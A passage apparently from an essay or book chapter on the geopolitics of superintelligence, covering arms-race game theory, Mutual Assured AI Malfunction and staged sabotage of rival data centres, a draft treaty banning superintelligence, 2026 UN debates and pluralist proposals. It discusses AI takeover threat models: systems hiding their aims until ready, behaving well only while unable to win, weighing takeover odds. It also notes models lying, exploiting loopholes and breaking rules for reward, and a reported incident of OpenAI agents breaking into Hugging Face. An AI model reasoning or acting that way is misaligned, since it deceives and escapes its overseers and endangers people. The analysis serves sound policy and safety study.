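The conclusion depends on how dangerous racing is. If a state racing alone faced less than a 25% chance of disaster, it would expect more than 3 points, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. A government confident that it can control its AI and finish before anyone attacks can therefore accept that superintelligence would be decisive and still want to race.

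The choice to race also depends on how bad people think defeat is. The table scores defeat and disaster equally, at 0. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might think this way, as some did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red". If both states instead lost 4 points in a disaster, each would do better by holding back whatever the other did. A state would then prefer to let its rival race alone, because joining in would make a catastrophe for both more likely.

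One way out of the trap is to win before the rival realises what is at stake, but this requires discretion. A president who tells the General Assembly that the winner of superintelligence wins everything makes rivals more likely to realise it too. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes a related objection to *Situational Awareness*, arguing that treating AI as a contest for national survival helps create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner says he is describing. This is plausible, though a government could also come to see AI as such a contest by watching what AI systems can do.

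### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race, of which the most familiar is that the United States might lose. At most one country can win, and a country that starts a race may provoke its rival into an effort it would not otherwise have made.

The second danger is war. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a state that felt it was falling behind might let a machine make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, designed to help launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership had been killed, is a precedent. Rival states would also struggle to judge each other's strength, because they cannot count AI the way they count missiles. Both sides might expect to win, and one might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces.

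Rendall and colleagues are cautious about predicting a preventive war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

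The last danger is losing control of AI, in which case no country would win. Unsafe AGI is quicker to build than safe AGI, so a race favours whoever takes less care. Racing also encourages secrecy, leaves less time for research on misalignment and makes it harder for the leading countries to do that research together. About 40% of the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also point out that some current systems knowingly break rules to get a reward in training.

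The danger grows with the number of competitors, since the least cautious one may decide what happens to everyone. If ten projects each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging their system safe to release, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though most were never likely to get near the frontier.

Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be extremely dangerous, which is why he wants a comfortable lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes too much, namely that China won't attack while the United States pulls ahead, and will then either give in to threats or be defeated with acceptable losses. They warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power at home. The plan also requires a government that cares about safety, and they see little sign of that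 in the Trump administration. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark notes that Amodei's plan for a coalition, or "entente", is also called "hegemony" and "crush China" in private. He argues that it would harm American national security whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

These objections do not show that a country would be safer if it slowed down alone. If the United States held back and China went ahead without much care, Americans would still face the danger of humans losing control of a superintelligence, and they would have less influence over how that danger was handled. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to misalignment even with rivals, because no government gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent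 the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research would help even without a treaty, but only if the rival used it.

### Is China racing?

The case for an American race is much stronger if China is already trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find little evidence that it is. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and actions do not obviously suggest that it is trying to beat the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which may gain from lighter regulation and more public money.

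American behaviour does not fit the story perfectly either. The US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and it allows Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to allow this if it believed that the winner of the race would control the world.

There is some evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had made AGI its primary objective. But one company's goal does not show that there is a national programme, and China can compete hard in useful AI products without trying to reach superintelligence first. Public behaviour is also weak evidence of secret plans. Before world leaders met at the UN in September 2026, more than 20 of them called for binding safety rules on advanced AI. Roytburg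 reports that neither the United States nor China joined them. So China may be showing restraint, but that does not yet amount to support for binding limits.

Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" China's leaders woke up to AGI. He expected them to notice signs such as the early automation of software engineering and rapidly growing AI revenue. AI agents now play a crucial role in building AI, yet Rendall and colleagues, writing in 2026, still see no clear sign that China is racing. This counts against his prediction, although China's leaders may have noticed the change and be unable to match American computing power. Basing policy on the assumption that they will never race would be reckless. But an American crash programme could start the race it was meant to win, and the evidence for that danger is now at least as good as the evidence for a secret Chinese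 programme.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence could be decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they write that a country with sole possession of it might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But they expect the other great powers to stop any country from gaining sole possession. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

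Suppose one state starts a project to build superintelligence and dominate the world with it. If it keeps control of the system, its rivals may lose their independence. If it loses control, everyone may die. The rivals have reason to stop the project in either case, so they do not need to predict which will happen. They could respond in stages:

1. Spies, hackers and satellites watch the project and try to judge how close it is to success.
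2. If it looks dangerous, the rivals sabotage it secretly, for instance by corrupting a training run or getting an insider to damage equipment.
3. If that fails, they use open cyberattacks on the data centres or the power supply.
4. As a last resort, they destroy the data centres with missiles or other physical attacks.

A government that expects rivals to sabotage its bid for AI dominance has little reason to begin one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want this threat to prevent what they call a strategic monopoly, so that several powers remain at the top and no singleton forms. AI development could continue as long as nobody made a bid for dominance. They think great powers already have much of the ability to carry out such sabotage, and they regard a Manhattan-style project as a mistake because rivals could easily find and attack a vast desert data centre.

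The paper also suggests ways to make the threats less likely to cause a war by accident. Governments could explain in advance how they would respond to different actions, build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to avoid false alarms. Besides deterrence, the paper recommends keeping dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists, and making chips in the United States so that the country would depend less on Taiwan.

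### Could the threat work?

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires a state to discover a rival's project and stop it in time. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and a few surviving warheads would be enough to destroy several cities. If rivals had a 70% chance of noticing an AI project early enough, and their sabotage then had a 70% chance of working, they would stop it only 49% of the time. If a stopped project could restart once at the same odds, its overall chance of success would rise from 51% to about 76%.

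Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Detection is one of the main difficulties. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an important advance in AI might be a few lines of code that make existing computers much more productive. Satellites can find a large data centre and measure its heat, but they cannot show what it is computing. Spies might find out, and weak security at AI companies would help them. Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down American laboratories therefore conflicts with MAIM, because protecting their secrets would leave China less able to tell whether it had anything to fear.

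David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, considers how MAIM would have to change to meet the usual conditions for deterrence (*Refining MAIM*, 2025). One condition is that rivals know what will provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about an intelligence explosion, but AI already does part of the work of building AI, and there may be no clear moment when ordinary assistance becomes a bid for dominance. By the time everyone agreed that this had happened, it might be too late to act. An earlier trigger for attack, such as a limit on computing power, would be easier to see but would also stop much harmless work. If states agreed on such a limit and let inspectors check it, they would be close to the kind of treaty that Aschenbrenner thinks they cannot reach.

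Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND raised further doubts in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Sabotage might only delay a country with computing spread over many sites, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. A state that expected an attack might hide its work, disperse it or strike first. Covert sabotage would be less provocative than bombing, but rivals may learn little from a threat that nobody openly makes or carries out.

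Defenders of MAIM can reply that it need not be as reliable as nuclear deterrence. A leader who is unsure what would provoke sabotage may stop well short of it, and even a 49% chance of losing an enormously expensive project could be discouraging. Governments that feared for their survival would also consider sabotage even without a written strategy, so it is better to discuss the rules beforehand. This is a good argument for hotlines and clear warnings, but a weaker one for relying on MAIM, because a state that believed superintelligence would bring it permanent supremacy might accept very long odds.

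Deterrence also requires rivals to believe in the danger. If Chinese leaders think superintelligence is science fiction, they have no reason to threaten an American project, and without a threat the United States is not deterred. They might change their minds only after seeing an intelligence explosion begin. They would then have months, or perhaps weeks, to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed country, with no agreed red lines and little idea of how much time was left.

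## The case for banning superintelligence, and what enforcing a ban would require

Aschenbrenner wants democracies to win the race to superintelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can win it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, the system will escape control and everyone on Earth will die. It would make no difference which country built it, because the machine would hold the power. If they are right, the only safe policy is for every country to stop trying to build one.

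### Why no country would keep control

Their argument has six main steps.

1. Developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts up to trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs score well. Nobody can reliably read a system's goals in its weights or write new goals into them.
2. Training a system to finish long and difficult tasks makes it good at pursuing goals despite obstacles.
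3. Its goals will probably differ from the ones its developers had in mind. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet people invented contraception and sweeteners without calories.
4. Few of the goals it might have would leave room for human beings. A superintelligence might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or destroy what they need to live while it pursued something else.
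5. It would win a conflict with humanity, because it would plan and invent better than people and could hide its aims until it was ready.
6. Humanity would get no second attempt. Developers can safely test only systems that are too weak to take over, so they would discover a fatal mistake when it was too late to correct it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for the early steps of this argument. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Users can still get leading models to break their developers' rules by wording requests carefully. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, although developers have tried to train them not to. This shows that developers do not get exactly the behaviour they want, but it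 is weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to disempower humanity, because a system can break rules without seeking power.

The sixth step is about why a small flaw could matter so much. Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its failures, but they might not get that chance after an AI takeover. An optimist can reply that developers will learn a lot from systems slightly too weak to take over. However, a system might behave well only while it had no chance of succeeding, and nobody can safely check what it would do with a real chance.

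The case for a ban does not require extinction to be nearly certain, as the book claims it is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and 38% of respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at least that high. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to about 820 million expected deaths.

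Delay could also lead to deaths if a safe superintelligence would have cured diseases. About 60 million people die each year. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, a ban that removed the whole risk could last more than thirteen years before the deaths it allowed outnumbered the lives it was expected to save. To justify a ban of several decades, a supporter would need a higher estimate of the risk, a less hopeful view of the benefits, or some concern for future generations.

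### Would an AI want power?

The fourth step depends partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. An AI that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to prove theorems would both benefit from staying switched on and having more computers. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines how far this reasoning applies to power in general.

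Tarsney imagines an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of several outcomes. Each outcome has a score, and the agent follows the strategy with the highest expected score. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney assigns the scores at random, without favouring any outcome. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes.

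Suppose an agent with random goals has two options: one lets it choose between outcomes A and B, and the other lets it choose among A, B and C. A third of the time it likes C best, so it takes the second option. Otherwise the two options are equally good, and it picks one at random. It therefore takes the second, more powerful option two-thirds of the time, but prefers it only a third of the time. If an option expands the agent's abilities in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

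Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what such agents will choose. For example, an agent might have two options that affect which of four outcomes occurs. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, with a sixth for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome can avoid it with the first option, but has a one-in-six chance of getting it with the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has a one-in-three chance of getting it with the first option and a one-in-two chance with the second. We therefore cannot say which option an agent is more likely to take without knowing something about its goals.

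The prediction becomes firmer when the agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation has a higher expected score, whatever the agent wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. A singleton doesn't need absolute power, because a world government could be supreme and still be unable to cure a disease. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting how an AI will behave in a world with many strong powers, where nobody can hope to come close to absolute power.

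Seeking absolute power may not be worth the risk to an AI. Suppose a successful takeover would give it a score of 1 and a failed one a score of 0. If it expects 0.2 from cooperating with people, it should attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 20%, but if it expects 0.9, it needs a chance above 90%. Giving AI systems goals that they can largely satisfy under human control could therefore make a takeover less likely, even if those goals were slightly wrong.

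Tarsney does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe. He assumes that agents maximise their expected scores, but doubts the usual arguments that every highly capable agent must do so. Some agents might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Most importantly, developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, and Tarsney is unsure whether training away dangerous tendencies will be difficult. His results support the fourth step for a system that has badly wrong goals and a good chance of taking over, but they leave open whether training will produce such a system.

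### From a public statement to a draft treaty

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until two conditions are met. According to the Future of Life Institute, these are broad agreement among scientists that it can be built safely and kept under control, and "strong public buy-in". The ban would therefore remain if scientists considered superintelligence safe but the public did not want it. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right.

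One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the statement as a call for a global ban, in contrast to the 2023 call for a temporary pause. How long the ban would last is unknown. The statement does not specify whether the public in every country would have to consent, or who would judge whether scientists agreed, so one government might declare the conditions for lifting the ban met while another disagreed.

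Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Scher and colleagues give three practical reasons to act soon. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, AI chips become harder to track as they spread, and once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as what they train next.

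Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a definition similar to the test of power in Sanders and Casar's bill. Since nobody can measure in advance whether an AI will have this ability, the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations developers may use in training.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
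| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that already exists | Prohibited, with the same possible exceptions |

By 2025, some companies had already trained models with more computation than the upper limit would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using such models but could not improve them much.

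Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Members would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train a modest model but would struggle to reach the prohibited range. The plan relies on the fact that few companies can make advanced AI chips and that big data centres use a lot of power.

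Limits on computation alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a system that now needs 10²⁴ operations to train would need only 10²², and its makers could train it in a week without permission. The draft therefore also prohibits or controls research that would make general AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Inspectors would interview researchers and might track where they work, and informants could claim asylum.

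These measures would restrict scientific freedom far more than the limits on training would. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research but see no alternative. They estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, so tracking the most important ones might be feasible.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought inspectors could concentrate on new training because existing models did not seem able to do much to advance AI research. AI agents now play a crucial part in building AI, so a ban that began today would probably also have to control what people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues expected that to be harder and more invasive.

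### The UN debate of September 2026

Support for some kind of control was strong when world leaders met at the United Nations in September 2026. According to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned on 21 September that safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. This declaration appears to be the appeal for binding safety measures that the United States and China did not join. Roytburg describes the appeal's supporters as mostly European.

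The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "the responsible pacing of AI" and additional safeguards, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* Pacing could mean slowing development without banning it. Less than an hour after Guterres spoke, Trump rejected international control. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred cooperation.

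On 23 September, Amodei, Altman and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue addressed the Security Council at a session that France had called. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He and Amodei asked governments to set safeguards and to prevent one company or country from concentrating the power of AI. Amodei's requests included an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing them. Governments could do all of this without banning superintelligence or creating an authority above themselves.

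The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked the Council for a licensing system for the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said such concerns were no reason to pause development or create a "new global governance structure". China called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026), though it had not supported the earlier call for binding measures.

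Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted individual countries to act immediately. He called on them to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, stop AI from improving itself, and shut unsafe companies out of their markets. A country with a large market could pressure companies this way without a world authority, but it would have much less influence over a secret military project, which has no customers to lose.

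Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, also met in Washington that week. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The US government now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name does not mean that the two countries planned to discuss a ban.

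The agreement still resembles the beginning of the gradual route that Scher and colleagues suggest. On that route, the United States and China would start with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then warn each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits on training. A channel for incidents is useful even if they never go further, because it could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack.

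### Would an enforceable ban need a singleton?

Trump's phrase "globalist scheme" expresses a suspicion that world government would be introduced covertly. A serious argument supports that suspicion, because an organisation strong enough to enforce a ban on every state, including the nuclear powers, would be a singleton even if its charter covered only AI.

Supporters of a treaty can answer that arms control has often worked without such an organisation. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of missile sites under treaties signed in 1987 and 1991, and neither gained authority over the other. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities but does not govern the countries that own them.

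Scher and colleagues concede that these precedents show what governments can agree to but do not guarantee that the same methods would work for AI. The world survived North Korea leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and building a bomb, but they think it might not survive a single unauthorised superintelligence. Their draft therefore treats states that stay out or leave much more harshly than the non-proliferation treaty does.

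| | United States and China | Other members | States that refuse to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over the rules | Each can veto decisions and amendments | They can make recommendations | None |
| Inspection of a suspected secret site | Each can veto an inspection, even on its own territory | They must grant access within 24 hours if both superpowers approve | Members can watch from outside and share intelligence |
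| Large clusters of AI chips | Allowed under inspection | Allowed under inspection | Members would normally refuse to supply the chips |
| Response to a forbidden project | Sanctions, then possibly force | Sanctions, then possibly force | Sanctions, then possibly force |

The two superpowers could later admit other countries to their executive council. Until they did, they could amend the treaty for all its members without a wider vote.

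A country without nuclear weapons might refuse to join and start training a model above the limit. The draft assumes that any such project is meant to build superintelligence. Members would normally begin with measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time to try them, any member could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would not need permission first, though the executive council would review the attack. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop when the danger was over, and it could not annex territory or use the attack to change the government.

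A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, it could face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

The draft justifies such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one in any ordinary sense. Members could promise not to punish one another for enforcing the ban, but they could not waive the rights of a country that had not agreed to it. That country's complaint about lost sovereignty would be justified, even though it kept control of its taxes, schools and courts.

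Enforcing the ban against a superpower would be much more dangerous. The draft's examples of forceful action include the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither country had nuclear weapons. If China decided to build superintelligence, the United States could threaten its data centres, but attacking them would risk nuclear war. China would have the same problem if the United States broke the ban. The treaty would therefore put most countries under a hierarchy in matters of AI but leave anarchy between the United States and China, so it would not create a singleton unless those two reliably acted as one.

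This leaves the ban weakest against the countries most able to break it, though it could still improve on the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. Inspectors would know where most of the chips were, and a training limit would make violations clear to both sides. Scher and colleagues also mention kill switches that would let each superpower permanently disable the other's chips. If neither country could remove the switches or secretly replace the chips, each could stop the other without bombing it. This arrangement would be closer to Deudney's negarchy, in which the members restrain one another, than to a world government.

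No such arrangement could be guaranteed to work for ever. If a ban had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 26% chance of failing within 30 years and a 63% chance within a century. Enforcement could also become more intrusive over time. If forbidden research continued in secret and methods kept improving threefold each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

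They also recognise that governments could misuse centralised chips and lists of researchers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous because between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. Their worry that a handful of people may rule if control succeeds differs from the worry in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that everyone may die if control fails. A ban would guard against both dangers, but its inspectors would need supervision.

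Enforcing a permanent ban against every state would require something very like a singleton, but a ban lasting a few decades might not, as long as the United States and China both believed that neither could control a superintelligence. Each would then have a selfish reason to obey and less reason to fear that the other would cheat. Their belief that control is impossible could weaken as alignment research improved. One government might decide that alignment was solved while the other still thought that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues suggest ending the ban with a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously, but the two governments would have to agree on when it was safe to begin and who would control the result.

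## The case for many powers, and whether many AI systems would check one another

When a ban on superintelligence ended, somebody would have to decide who controlled the first superintelligence. Supporters of many powers think nobody should control it alone, because they do not trust anyone with that much power and want a world varied enough for some people to notice and correct the mistakes of others. Many of them also expect rival AI systems to restrain one another. An attack in July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together against another company, provides some evidence about whether they would.

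### Why nobody should hold undivided power

The political case for many powers is much older than AI. In the republican tradition, the body of thought about self-governing republics, people can lose their security to unrestrained neighbours or to an unrestrained ruler. Deudney built his theory of international security on this double danger. A world state might end war between nations, but its subjects would then need protection from it. In *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), Deudney and Singh apply this tradition to the control of superintelligence. The tradition's usual remedy is to divide power, so that an official who wants to abuse it needs help from others who have reasons to refuse.

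Divided power also helps people who mean well. As Bostrom conceded, they can learn from neighbours who tried something else. Such learning matters more if nobody yet knows how people should live alongside superintelligent machines.

Dividing power too far has its own dangers. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes freedom as a narrow corridor between a state that people cannot restrain and one too weak to protect them. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving officials much better surveillance or by making private groups so capable that the state loses its authority over them. A company might even become the ruler, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, lists as one meaning of "AI dictatorship".

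Some supporters also think that plurality would help democracies compete. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralisation, and that an authoritarian government could not copy a pluralist system without losing control. That is a good reason for a democracy not to imitate its rival, but it does not show that the pluralist side would win a war.

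A harder objection is that constitutional checks need force behind them. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that an agency with the only superintelligence could ignore the legislature and defeat any army sent to seize its data centres. If so, dividing legal authority would achieve little unless several institutions also had systems of comparable strength.

Rost (2026) adds in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. A court can restrain a minister because the judges can understand what the minister did. Judges who could not follow a superintelligence's reasoning would need another AI system to explain it, and they would have to know whether that system served their interests.

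### Defensive technology and personal superintelligence

Spreading powerful tools widely is safe only if defenders can keep up with attackers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this the basis of "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that protect without giving anyone power over others, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. Small communities have often been able to govern themselves in places that are easy to defend, such as the Swiss mountains. If technology made everyone easier to defend, there would be less need for the policing that Bostrom imagined for a world where mass destruction is easy.

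Buterin worried that relying on many AIs to keep one another in check, which some call "polytheistic" AI, would produce an unstable balance. His efforts to keep Ethereum decentralised had taught him how strongly such systems tend to concentrate. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested an emergency measure that would cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies, and the approval would have to cover every chip or none. Because nobody could use the measure to stop only a rival, it would restrain everyone without putting anyone in command.

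Mark Zuckerberg is more confident that power would stay balanced. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that no single superintelligence could be good to everybody, because people's values conflict and it would have to favour some over others. He would give each person an agent that shares that person's goals, and he expects people, businesses and several leading AI companies to check one another. If only one side in a lawsuit had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that side might win even when it was in the wrong, but if everybody had one, trials could be fairer than they are now.

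The example works because a trial has a judge and lets both sides speak. A biological attack has neither, and the attacker may need to succeed only once. Zuckerberg expects the police and armed forces to have more computing power than criminals. He is less certain about biological weapons, since there are few precedents, and he would concentrate on controlling dangerous materials because knowledge is harder to contain.

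Zuckerberg also describes a problem that could defeat his plan. An AI system that improved itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. With 1% of the world's computing capacity, it would then produce more intelligence than the other 99%. Zuckerberg hopes that several companies will reach self-improvement at about the same time, and he wants them to devote most of their computers to users' goals. The essay gives little reason to expect this timing, beyond the speed at which companies copy one another. Giving users most of the computers also wouldn't help if the remaining few became 100 times more productive.

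Meta has a commercial interest in this philosophy. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", which brings in most of Meta's revenue. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that Meta has struggled to keep up with rivals that do not release their models openly. They quote Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, who agreed that open-source AI is valuable but said only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems.

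Zuckerberg's motives do not make his argument wrong, but Lane's remark points to a weakness in it. A billion personal agents running on one company's model would not be independent powers, because they would share any flaws in the model and the company might be able to change them all with one update. Zuckerberg says he should not be the sole decision-maker and has given Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for new models. He also acknowledges that Meta remains founder-controlled.

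### Superintelligence without a single agent

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might let a machine improve itself very quickly. Hanson replied that ability comes mostly from a huge number of small discoveries, which many groups make and then share or sell. A project that worked alone would lack the others' discoveries, just as a city that stopped trading would have to make everything itself. Modern AI supports Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge, since language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But few companies can afford to train the best models, so the industry is far more concentrated than an ordinary market.

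Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a fuller alternative, which he called comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Developers would automate one task after another, including those involved in AI research. One service might propose designs for a chip and another might test them, each with a fixed budget and a deadline. Eventually some services would create new ones, so the collection could provide any ability people wanted. AI would improve AI, as in an intelligence explosion, but no single system would have to rewrite itself or pursue long-term goals in the world.

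One objection to Drexler's scheme is that customers want agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system acting on its own will usually outperform one that only advises, because it doesn't have to wait for a person and can choose what to learn next. Companies have since deployed AI agents widely. Drexler's scheme allows agents that do bounded jobs, but it would be hard to sustain if open-ended agents proved much more profitable.

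Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents, none of which is generally intelligent. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent receives the request, asks a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, and then writes the summary.

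Their main argument is economic. The best general model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper systems that are good enough, and this demand produces many specialized systems. Common communication standards then make it easy for them to find and hire each other. People might also be part of the patchwork, perhaps doing physical jobs for AI agents that set the goals.

A patchwork could become dangerous without anyone noticing. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but nobody releases a patchwork, and a better way of assigning tasks might suddenly make the existing agents much more capable as a group. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone. They would also keep agents in controlled markets, separated from the open internet and real financial systems, and have people check important outputs.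 *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that if nobody designs such markets, agents will by default join the human economy.

These theories are about how many agents there will be, which is a separate question from how many powers there will be. One company could own all of Drexler's services, and a world government could run on a patchwork of AI systems. World order depends on whether the owners of the parts can refuse the centre's commands. If Hanson is right that progress depends on trade, they might be able to refuse, because the centre would lose more than it gained by driving its suppliers away.

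### What competition could do to people

Even if many powers survived, ordinary people might do badly. Much of the chapter on multipolar outcomes in Bostrom's 2014 book concerns wages. If an AI system can do a job for $1 an hour, and its owner can copy it freely, a person will struggle to charge much more than $1 for the same work. Bostrom compares human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s as cars and tractors replaced them.

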